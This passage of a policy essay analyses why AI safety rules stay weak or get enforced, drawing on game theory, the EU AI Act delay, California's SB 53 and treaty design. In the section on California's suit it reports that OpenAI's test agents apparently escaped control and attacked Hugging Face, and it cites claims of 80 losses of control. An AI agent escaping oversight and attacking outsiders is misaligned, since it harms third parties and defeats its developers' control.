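Other assumptions give more encouraging results. In *Strategic Voting on Environmental Policy Making*, Nishimura and Terai (2010) studied governments that set their policies separately. Electing a less green politician makes the other country do more if the countries' efforts are substitutes, while electing a greener one has that effect if they are complements. In one example with substitutes, the elected politician cares two-thirds as much about the environment as the typical voter. In one with complements, the politician cares a third more than the typical voter, and if the least careful country alone determines the result,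 twice as much. *Does Strategic Voting Undermine the Success of an International Environmental Agreement?* finds that when two countries differ, one elects a greener government and the other a less green one, but the treaty still improves on no cooperation.

Strategic delegation is a weak explanation for lax AI rules so far. It requires voters to predict how a foreign government will respond to their choice of leader, and in 2026 most Americans seem to have voted on the cost of living. The explanation is more plausible when legislators or presidents delegate, because they choose negotiators knowing whom those negotiators will face.

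### How weakness at home can help abroad

Robert Putnam described a related advantage in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). A leader who negotiates abroad also has to persuade people at home to accept the deal. Putnam calls the deals they would accept the leader's win-set. When the win-set is small, the leader can credibly refuse concessions. During the Panama Canal negotiations, for example, the American secretary of state warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to approve the treaty.

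A small win-set also makes negotiations more likely to fail. Suppose two countries need a total effort of 10 and would normally contribute 5 each. If one country's legislature will accept no more than 3, the other country has to contribute at least 7. If its legislature will accept no more than 6, there is no deal, even though both leaders want one.

In AI talks, such as those the United States and China began planning in September 2026, a hostile Senate could help an American negotiator win more concessions from China while leaving American developers with weaker obligations. Public demand works differently, because the negotiator can credibly refuse a symbolic agreement if voters would punish the president for signing it.

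The obstacles to passing a law can also protect it from repeal. Harstad points out that a country's promise is more credible if several people have to agree before the country can break it. A rival might have good reason to put more faith in a law that only Congress can repeal than in a presidential order that the next president can cancel.

### Why large markets can pull rules upwards

In a race to the bottom, governments weaken their rules to attract or keep companies. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) describes pressure in the opposite direction, which he called the California effect. American law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the federal government did, and later let other states copy them. Carmakers could not give up so many customers, so they built cars that met California's limits. Once they had paid to do so, they had less reason to oppose similar limits elsewhere.

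Anu Bradford made a similar argument about the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). The EU can set standards for companies worldwide without a treaty, but Bradford lists demanding conditions. The market must be large, and its regulators must be able and willing to impose strict rules. The rules must govern something that can't easily move, such as sales to European consumers. Companies must also find it cheaper to follow the strict rules everywhere than to make a separate version for Europe.

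A race to the bottom is most likely when a rule applies to companies based on where they work and they can easily move. Pressure toward stricter rules is most likely when a rule applies to what companies sell, the market is too valuable to leave, and making one version of a product costs less than making two.

AI rules vary in how much they protect people in other countries. Training a frontier model is expensive, and developers sell much the same model in many countries, so a duty to test it for dangerous abilities in Europe protects people elsewhere too. A feature added after training is easier to switch off in one region, so a rule requiring it may protect only the people where the rule applies. Companies can also withhold a product from a region. In 2024, Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because European regulation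 was too unpredictable. That dispute mainly concerned data protection, but companies could respond to AI rules in the same way.

Upward pressure on safety rules is weakest between the United States and China. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so Beijing can't influence them by threatening to close its market. The EU could impose the same requirements on American and Chinese models sold in Europe, but not on models that either country's military keeps for itself.

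### Does the China argument hold?

Trump's warning about falling behind China fits his administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, in which it described a race for global dominance and promised to remove regulatory obstacles. In the model's terms, the administration believes d is large and q is close to zero.

Beijing has shown no more interest in slowing down than Washington has. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 90 per cent adoption of AI agents and devices by 2030. American officials therefore have reason to doubt that China would match an American limit on frontier AI development.

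China has binding AI rules. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on content, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated material. These rules concern social control and consumer protection more than catastrophic accidents, and the 2023 rules exempt research that companies don't offer to the public. All these rules could still slow Chinese developers down. The United States had no comparable federal law when Beijing adopted them, so Beijing's reasons were probably domestic.

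China has AI rules of its own, which weakens the claim that any American duty would burden only American companies. There is still the narrower worry that a long pause in training would let China catch up. How much a rule reduces the leader's advantage depends on how long it delays the leader and how far behind the rival is. A month of testing could erase a one-month lead but would matter little to a leader a year ahead. The effect also depends on whether the rule applies to sales, because Chinese companies that wanted American customers would then have to pass the same tests.

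Fear of China may not fully explain the administration's AI policy. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. A government that cared only about keeping its lead would have been reluctant to let its rival buy the hardware. Supporters argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology, so the administration's fear may still be sincere. But the decision suggests that business interests also matter, and those interests would oppose costly safety rules even if China adopted them.

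### Why the EU delayed its high-risk duties

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, when the United States had no comparable federal law. A government can therefore adopt binding rules even when a rival has not. One likely reason is that the Act covers AI systems sold or used in the EU wherever their developers are based, so developers would not become exempt by moving abroad.

Two years later, the EU postponed part of the Act. Duties on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026 but will now begin in December 2027. Duties on AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, were delayed by a year, to August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates and reports that the law delaying these duties also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

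Competition played a part. In a 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned that heavy regulation was holding back the continent's technology companies. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Two months later, Draghi called for a pause in its rules for high-risk AI systems.

There was also a practical reason for the delay. The European Commission had asked standards bodies to spell out what compliance would involve, and they missed their 2025 deadline. Without a delay, companies would have had to meet legal duties before the technical standards explaining them were finished. The Commission's first proposal for the delay would have let the duties start earlier if the standards were ready, which suggests that the missing standards were a real reason for it.

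Rivals' lax rules can't explain the delay by themselves, because rivals were lax in 2024 too. Since then, European leaders had grown more worried about falling behind, the standards were running later, and Washington was pushing harder. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. If that threat influenced the EU, it did so through fear of retaliation rather than fear of losing customers to less regulated competitors.

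The EU's choice of which duties to postpone fits domestic lobbying and concern about compliance costs better than a simple race to build the most capable models. It postponed the high-risk duties, which fall on thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers as well as on developers. It kept the timetable for the Act's separate duties on the most capable general-purpose models, although the race with America and China is fiercest there and most developers of those models are foreign. The delay probably lost politicians few votes, because few of the voters who welcomed the Act in 2024 would have known when each duty was due to begin.

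Nobody can reliably measure how much competition contributed to the delay. The most plausible explanation is that worry about competitiveness made European leaders willing to reopen the law, while the missing standards largely determined which duties they postponed. If the standards are ready well before the next deadline, in December 2027, and the EU postpones the duties again, competition or lobbying will become a much more likely explanation.

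## Why enforcement decides whether a domestic rule binds

A law can change nothing if companies expect not to be caught breaking it or if the fine is smaller than what they save, and voters may never notice. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), the political scientist Murray Edelman argued that regulation often turns out this way. A new law reassures a worried but unorganised public, which moves on to other matters. The companies it targets are organised, so they keep watching how officials apply it and often get much of what they want.

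### What the White House accord asks of companies

In the accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the arrangement. This looks a lot like regulation, but part of it repeats what many developers were already doing, since Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that they already had internal safety teams. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. Two companies could therefore pass very different tests and make the same claim.

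On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that each company would hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Voters will be able to learn from the news whether a company hired an auditor, but it will be much harder for them to learn whether the auditor found a serious fault, because auditors report to the company's own board.

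The accord may have more legal force than its wording suggests, because a company that publicly promises safety controls it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers, and states can sue over that. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust concerns. Private plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Companies have much less to fear from such suits when a statute requires them to follow a shared standard, which is one reason a cautious developer might prefer a binding rule.

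### When breaking a rule pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic logic of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

This assumes that an enforcer always acts on what it finds. If it sometimes looks away, the condition becomes

probability of detection × probability that the enforcer acts × penalty > gain from the breach

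Suppose a frontier developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a required risk assessment and releasing a model early. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, or $600 million for this developer, for breaches of its duties on general-purpose models.

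| Maximum penalty | Chance of detection | Chance the enforcer acts | Expected penalty | Does the breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100% | 100% | $1 million | yes |
| $600 million | 20% | 100% | $120 million | no |
| $600 million | 20% | 30% | $36 million | yes |
| $600 million | 5% | 100% | $30 million | yes |

A fine of $1 million per violation doesn't deter this developer, even if punishment is certain, unless a court counts more than 50 violations. The larger fine deters it only if it thinks it has more than about an 8 per cent chance of paying. A legislature can raise the penalty by amending a bill, but detecting violations requires inspectors who understand frontier models, and most people with that knowledge work for the developers.

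Besides being fined, a company caught breaking a rule can lose customers and staff because of the scandal, and a court can order it to stop what it is doing. The calculation also leaves out the fact that some developers care about right and wrong. But if only those developers obey the rule, their less scrupulous competitors gain an advantage.

### Groups that vote for their own sanctions

Experiments on small groups show that a sanction's effect depends on how it was imposed as well as on its size. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman tested this in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010). Students in groups of four played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Two cooperators earned 50 points each and two defectors 40 each, while a lone defector earned 60 and left the cooperator with 10. After ten rounds, the students voted on whether to fine lone defectors 12 points. The fine would cut the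 reward for defecting against a cooperator from 60 to 48, less than the 50 from cooperating. But a player who expected the other to defect would still do better by defecting, so the fine would not guarantee cooperation.

The computer then randomly either followed a group's vote or ignored it and chose for the group. This let the researchers compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, some because their group had chosen it and others because the computer had imposed it. The fine's effect on cooperation was about 40 per cent greater when the group had chosen it.

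That result is encouraging for democratic rules in general, but most of the extra cooperation may not carry over to AI. The students were voting on a fine that they themselves might pay, while citizens voting on AI rules would be deciding what companies pay. A developer that lobbied against a law has no obvious reason to feel bound by the public's choice.

Enforcement also creates its own free-rider problem, because people can follow the rules and still leave others to pay for punishing cheats. Christian Hilbe, Arne Traulsen and colleagues studied this in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities* (2014). Players contributed to a common fund and could also pay towards an authority that punished free-riders. They chose between two kinds of community. In one, the authority punished only people who gave nothing to the fund. In the other, it also punished people who gave to the fund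 but didn't pay for the authority.

When players could move between communities during the game, they drifted towards the more lenient one. When a single majority vote bound them for the whole game, they preferred the stricter one, and the group ended up better off. A player may want everyone to pay for enforcement and still leave a community that makes them pay. If developers can escape a rule by moving, one would expect them to drift the same way. A legislature that passes an AI law but gives the regulator no budget has, in effect, chosen lenient enforcement.

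Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues studied how many people a vote has to bind. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group of five. If they took more, later groups got nothing. The players lost nothing by emptying the pool, so their only reason to hold back was concern for strangers.

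When players decided individually how much to take, they almost always destroyed the resource. Most took no more than their sustainable share of 10, but a greedy minority took enough to ruin it. For example, if four players take 10 each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60, which exceeds the sustainable 50. In another version, all five voted on how much to take, and each received the median vote. Groups then consistently sustained the resource, because a majority of cooperators could restrain the rest.

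The vote failed when it bound only three of the five players. If the two unbound players took 20 units each, the other three would have to split 10 units, about 3 each, to save the pool. Hauser and colleagues also found that a vote binding everyone reassured conditional cooperators.

The White House accord doesn't bind its signatories, and other developers have promised nothing. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but it penalizes only developers that had over $500 million in revenue the year before. A well-funded start-up could train a dangerous model before it earned that much, without facing penalties. Few companies can afford such training, so this gap may be small in practice, but Hauser's experiment suggests that even one or two exceptions can matter when a single careless actor can do most of the damage.

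### How a low standard can reduce safety

Full compliance doesn't guarantee that a rule improves safety. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a general developer that creates an AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds.

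In the simplest case, revenue equals the final level of safety. If the companies split the revenue equally, the developer adds 0.25 units of safety and the specialist adds another 0.25, bringing the product to 0.5. Each company earns 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 on safety, and makes a profit of about 0.19.

Suppose the government requires the specialist to bring the product's safety up to 0.49, slightly less than the 0.5 the market already provides. The developer can then stop investing in safety, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference, and the product's safety falls to 0.49. The specialist spends 0.240 and receives 0.245 in revenue, a profit of about 0.005, while the developer spends nothing and earns 0.245.

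Safety can fall further. With these numbers, the developer gains by doing nothing whenever the required level is above 0.375, so a standard just above that reduces safety by almost a quarter. A standard below 0.375 has no effect, and one above 0.5 raises safety.

Setting standards for both companies avoids the problem. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would want that deal without a law, but the specialist would break it once the developer had done its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

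The model's result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that everyone follows the rules, so "weak" regulation means a low standard, not lax enforcement. The second is that customers reward safety, which is why companies would provide some without a law. Where customers can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one, companies provide less safety voluntarily, so a weak rule has less to displace. The result is most worrying for laws that regulate only the companies that use or adapt AI. SB 53 and the EU's duties on general-purpose models both apply to developers, so developers can't legally leave all the safety work to others.

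### Why trust should depend on the regulator's record

A regulator that enforces rules well can lose its incentive to keep enforcing them. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) show how in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, using a game with a user, a developer and a regulator. The developer and the regulator each gain 4 when the user adopts the AI system. The regulator's gain might come from taxes on AI sales that fund its budget. Making the system safe costs the developer 0.5, and enforcing the rules costs the regulator 0.5. If the regulator enforces the rules, a developer whose system is unsafe pays a penalty of 1.5.

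If users adopt AI whatever the regulator does, a regulator facing a safe developer gets a payoff of 3.5 by enforcing the rules and 4 by doing nothing, so it stops enforcing them. The developer then gets 3.5 for a safe system and 4 for an unsafe one, so it stops building safe systems. A government could pay the regulator a bonus for each unsafe developer it catches, but once developers complied, the regulator would have no one to catch and would earn no bonus.

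The incentives change if users adopt AI only when the regulator has a record of enforcing the rules. A regulator facing a safe developer now gets 3.5 by enforcing and nothing by being idle. If the regulator enforces, the developer gets 3.5 for a safe system and 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 for an unsafe one, so the regulator enforces and the developer builds a safe system. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) report in *Media and responsible AI governance* that their group had earlier reached this conclusion for whole populations of users, developers and regulators.

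Users' conditional trust can lead a regulator to enforce only if the regulator's record is public, users can do without the product, and the regulator's benefit from adoption exceeds the cost of enforcement. Buscemi and colleagues also considered an enforcement cost of 5. At that cost, the regulator would lose 1 by enforcing even if everyone adopted AI, so users' conditional trust couldn't give it a reason to enforce.

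Language models also played the three roles. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, conditional trust encouraged safe development and active regulation, but with Mistral Large it led to little trust. These runs are better evidence of how the two models behave than of how people or agencies would.

Users can also check developers directly. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats trust in a developer as checking on it less often, which saves users time or money. Suppose adoption is worth 4 to a developer in each of ten rounds, safety costs 1 and the penalty for an unsafe product is 0.5. If users never check, a developer earns 3 per round with a safe product and 3.5 with an unsafe one. If users check and abandon an unsafe product after one round, its developer averages only 0.35 per round. But users who have seen only safe products are tempted to stop checking, and then unsafe products earn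 more than safe ones again.

A penalty larger than the cost of safety removes that temptation. With a penalty of 1.5, the unsafe developer earns 2.5 even from users who never check, less than the 3 from being safe. Users still need affordable checks, because otherwise they may avoid AI entirely, and a developer with no customers has no reason to pay for safety. Bashir and colleagues found that safe, widely used AI emerged when the penalty exceeded the cost of safety and users could afford at least occasional checks. They assume that an unsafe developer always pays the penalty, so in practice the expected penalty must exceed the cost of safety.

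In both games, the people who might be harmed can protect themselves by refusing to use the product. This assumption fits a faulty medical chatbot much better than a frontier model that escapes its developer's control. The harm to Hugging Face did not come from choosing to adopt OpenAI's experimental agents, so caution as a customer would not have protected it. For such risks, voters rather than customers have to watch the regulator's record.

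### When the press can replace a regulator

Where no regulator exists, bad publicity might take the place of fines. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) give the example of OpenAI, which removed contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising the company, after the news site Vox exposed the clauses.

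In their model, users can pay for a news source that investigates developers and correctly identifies them as safe or unsafe with some probability, its accuracy. They can also rely on a free source that guesses. If users follow the investigative source, a safe developer loses some sales to false alarms and an unsafe one makes some sales by escaping notice. Safety pays when

(2 × accuracy − 1) × value of adoption > cost of safety

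If adoption is worth 4 and safety costs 1, the source has to be right more than 62.5 per cent of the time for developers to do better by being safe. At 90 per cent, a safe developer earns 2.6 and an unsafe one 0.4. At 60 per cent, the unsafe developer comes out ahead, 1.6 to 1.4. A source that guesses is right half the time, so it gives developers no reason to be safe because safe and unsafe ones are equally likely to gain adoption.

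In their simulations, media coverage could sustain safe development, but cooperation collapsed if reports were too unreliable, if good reporting cost users too much, or if safety cost developers too much. Success is also hard to maintain because when nearly all developers are safe, users get little from paying for investigations and have a reason to cancel their subscriptions.

News organisations have their own incentives too. In Balabanova and colleagues' model, a commentator gains reputation by being right and loses it by being wrong. Investigating pays if

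chance of a wrong guess × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong) > cost of investigating

If a guess is wrong half the time, being right is worth 2 and being wrong loses 1, an investigation is worthwhile only if it costs less than 1.5. Finding out whether a developer tested an unreleased model properly may cost far more than that. The press is probably a better substitute for a regulator when users can see the fault themselves or an employee leaks a document than when the evidence stays inside a laboratory.

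SB 53 makes reporters' work harder by exempting the safety incident reports that developers send to the state from California's public records law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This secrecy may make companies more willing to report, and it protects information that hackers could use. But the yearly summaries that the state will publish from 2027 will omit identifying details, so journalists and voters won't learn from them which company had the incidents.

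### What the rules provide

The instruments in the table differ most in who can act against a company and how much it stands to lose.

| Rule | Main duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start date | Enforcement by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | internal controls, outside auditor, board oversight | none | none | signed 29 September 2026 | voluntary milestones agreed |
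| California SB 53 | publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | state attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | attorney general monitoring AI companies; suit against OpenAI under other statutes |
| New York RAISE Act | publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | state attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 | not yet in force |
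| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | document models; for the most capable, also assess and reduce serious risks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | duties from August 2025 | power to fine began in August 2026 |

Illinois has gone further than most states to detect violations. Like other recent state laws, its SB 315 requires safety plans and incident reports, but Crowell & Moring single out Illinois for also requiring safety audits. They add that California passed laws in autumn 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors, which should make it harder for a developer to hire a lenient one.

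SB 53 is mainly management-based regulation, because each developer writes the framework it must follow. According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, and for making false statements about its safety. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A developer that promises more in its framework exposes itself to more liability, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to keep the framework vague.

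### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets California sue over conduct that another law forbids, so SB 53 may still play a part in the case.

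SB 53's definition of a reportable incident may be one reason for relying on older laws. The law gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack isn't known to have hurt anyone. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so lawyers could dispute whether the attack qualifies.

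According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. An enforcer that relies on a developer's own reports can't learn what the developer has missed. Bonta's office also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies being secretive. It says it published detailed technical and independent reports and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has tested the allegations.

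Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California is asking for $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If a court instead counted one violation for each of a million users misled about safety, the total would be $2.5 billion. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. Those remedies could deter other developers far more than the fines, because giving up the profits removes the gain from the breach.

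California had a financial reason not to sue OpenAI. Companies in the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A governor responsible for the budget might hesitate to antagonise these companies. But Californians elect their attorney general separately, and an attorney general can gain more from a popular lawsuit than from higher tax receipts. Attorney General Bonta sued two weeks after the November election, so he wasn't simply seeking votes in that election, though he may have been thinking of later ones.

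OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit even if California wins. A judgment against one developer imposes costs that its competitors escape, unless they expect to be sued next. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm linked to ChatGPT, so developers can't count on one friendly state to protect them. But those cases concern dangerous advice and harm to children, which leave victims and chat records behind. If a developer loses control of a model in testing and quietly repairs the damage, attorneys general may find no evidence of it.

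## How countries enforce rules on one another

California can sue OpenAI because American courts have power over the company. No court could fine the United States or China against its will for breaking an AI treaty, and either country could withdraw. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that each country must do better by joining than by staying out, and better by complying than by cheating. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett worked out how restrictive these conditions are.

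In the earlier example of ten identical countries, each country acting alone chooses an effort of 2 and gets 2 × 20 − 2 = 38, the benefit of everyone's effort minus the cost of its own. If all ten choose 20, each gets 2 × 200 − 200 = 200.

Now suppose that only some countries sign, and that each signatory makes the effort that is best for the signatories as a group, which is twice their number. If one of ten signatories leaves, the other nine reduce their effort from 20 to 18, and the leaver reduces its own to 2. The leaver then gets 2 × 164 − 2 = 326, compared with 200 as a signatory. Countries continue to gain by leaving until three signatories remain. Those three get 46 each and the seven outsiders get 62 each, but an outsider that joined as a fourth signatory would get only 56. In this kind of example, the stable number of signatories is three whether there are ten countries or a hundred.

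### Thresholds, tariffs and early warning

A minimum-participation threshold stops a treaty from taking effect until enough countries have joined. If the treaty above needs all ten, a country that refuses gets 38 instead of 200, so it should join. But the other nine may not carry out the threat to abandon the treaty, because they would each get 166 by going ahead without the holdout and 38 by giving up. A country that foresees this can stay out and get 326 if the others go ahead.

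The threat is more believable when a smaller group would achieve little. In the earlier two-country prisoner's dilemma, a country that passed a strict rule alone got −1, so it would have no reason to act without the other. A threshold might therefore suit an AI treaty that needed both the United States and China. It would get both countries to sign, but it wouldn't stop either from cheating afterwards.

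A second device is a trade penalty on outsiders. Suppose a treaty among the ten countries fixes each member's effort, and the other nine keep to it if one leaves:

| Effort required | Payoff if all comply | Payoff from leaving | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72 | 74 | 2 |
| 10 | 150 | 182 | 32 |
| 20 | 200 | 362 | 162 |

A treaty that requires half the ideal effort delivers about 70 per cent of the possible gain over 38 and needs only a fifth of the penalty that a treaty requiring the ideal effort would need.

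In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus studied a club whose members would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated the choices of 15 regions at carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 per tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no club that made more than minimal emissions cuts lasted. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region, but at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff left many outside.

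Members also need a reason to impose the penalty. A small tariff can provide one, because it may benefit a large importer by pushing down the prices foreign sellers charge. But Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with their own tariffs, and a large economy probably would.

The third device is verification, which has to reveal a breach early enough for other countries to respond. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two strict countries get 1 each, a country that cheats alone gets 2, and two lax countries get 0 each. Suppose two countries play this game every year, each will abandon its rule for good once it catches the other cheating, and the arrangement has a 10 per cent chance each year of ending for some other reason. A country that always complies can expect 10 in total. One that cheats can expect 2 if it is caught after one year, 8.2 after five years and 10.4 after seven,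 so a country gains by cheating only if it stays undetected for about seven years.

AI could leave much less time to detect a breach and respond. If two years of secret work also gave a country a lasting military advantage with an expected value of 8, it could expect 3.8 + 8 = 11.8 from cheating. Inspectors would then have to discover the breach early enough for the other country to act before the second year ended.

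### Montreal and Kyoto

Two environmental treaties show how much these devices matter. Countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Industrialised countries agreed in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 to limit greenhouse gases. The table uses figures from *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared official and academic estimates of how each treaty would affect the United States.

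| | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | strong, especially about skin cancer | majorities in favour, but few Americans put it first |
| Estimated US benefit | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Estimated US cost | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Industry | DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came to support international limits | fossil-fuel companies campaigned against it |
| Trade measures | ban on trade in CFCs with non-members | none |
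| Participation | every member of the United Nations | about 190 countries, but fewer than 40 with limits; the US never ratified |
| Outcome | countries phased out about 99 per cent of the listed chemicals | most countries with limits met them, but world carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012 |

The Montreal and Kyoto protocols could each take effect only after enough countries had joined. Montreal needed 11 countries that together used two-thirds of the chemicals it controlled. Kyoto needed 55 countries, including industrialised ones responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions. Kyoto took effect in 2005 without the United States, so its threshold did not force the most important holdout to join.

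*Environment and Statecraft* (Barrett, 2003) attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its trade ban. Once most large economies had joined, a country that stayed out lost its customers and suppliers, and each new member increased that loss. From 1990, rich countries also paid developing countries' extra costs through a common fund. The Kyoto Protocol had neither a trade ban nor an effective penalty for breaches. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period, but Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, withdrew.

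A simpler explanation is that CFCs were cheap to replace. The American figures support it. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would have been worth $1,373 billion to the United States even if no other country had acted, about 65 times the cost. A country in that position needs no tariff to persuade it. On the other hand, Kyoto looked like a bad bargain for Americans even if everyone complied. (Later research has put the damage from climate change much higher than the estimate behind the $12 billion.)

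Cheap substitutes can't explain everything, because many did not exist when countries signed. DuPont had stopped most of its research on them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation seemed likely. The prospect of a treaty helped make the substitutes available. Poorer countries also had less to gain and more reason to keep using CFCs. China and India joined only after the fund was created. Taiwan could not join because it is not a member of the United Nations, but it followed the treaty's timetable to avoid the trade ban.

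Most likely, low costs led rich countries to act, while money and the threat of lost trade brought in most of the others. Nobody can fully separate these effects, because low costs also made a modest trade threat sufficient, as in the example with ten countries. An AI treaty that requires developers to test models before release might cost them little, but one that requires a long pause in training would be expensive and would need a far larger penalty.

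The Montreal Protocol also had good verification, because scientists can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. The warning came about six years after the rise began, a delay the ozone layer could withstand.

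### Why elected governments sign weak treaties

Voters can punish a government that breaks its word, but elections can also weaken treaties, so they are not a reliable substitute for these devices. In *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (2020), Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad argue that a leader who wants to be re-elected may prefer a weak treaty, which they define as one that a country might not carry out in full.

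Suppose a country must give up 6 units of benefit to comply with a treaty. The president values the result at 5 units, the typical voter at 4 and the president's challenger at 1. Each of them favours complying if the value they place on the result plus the penalty for a breach exceeds 6.

| Penalty for a breach | President | Typical voter | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | would not comply | would not comply | would not comply |
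| 3 | would comply | would comply | would not comply |
| 6 | would comply | would comply | would comply |

With no penalty or a large one, both candidates would do the same thing, so the treaty gives voters no reason to prefer either. With a penalty of 3, only the president would do what the typical voter wants, so the president gains votes by signing a treaty that the challenger would break. Battaglini and Harstad find that leaders who sign treaties to win votes also promise more than they would if they didn't face an election.

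Voters in this example would reward the weak treaty even if they could tell it was weak, so nobody is deceiving them. In the earlier model, by contrast, governments chose symbolic rules because voters could not tell them from binding ones. Battaglini and Harstad describe their evidence as preliminary, so their argument shows that this could happen but not how often it does. If it applies to AI, an American president could campaign on a safety treaty with China that might not survive the next election, and China would have reason to doubt the treaty from the start.

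*National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (Michele Bättig and Thomas Bernauer, 2009) compared how 185 countries responded to climate change between 1990 and 2004. It found that more democratic countries made stronger political commitments, for example by ratifying agreements, but that democracy had no clear effect on emissions.

This gap between words and results doesn't prove that countries broke their promises. Emissions depend on wealth, industry and weather as well as policy, and commitments made in the late 1990s had little time to work by 2004. Most democracies with Kyoto limits later met them, though this is less impressive than it sounds because governments tend to commit to what they already expect to do. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that countries may comply with most treaties because most treaties require little.

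### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

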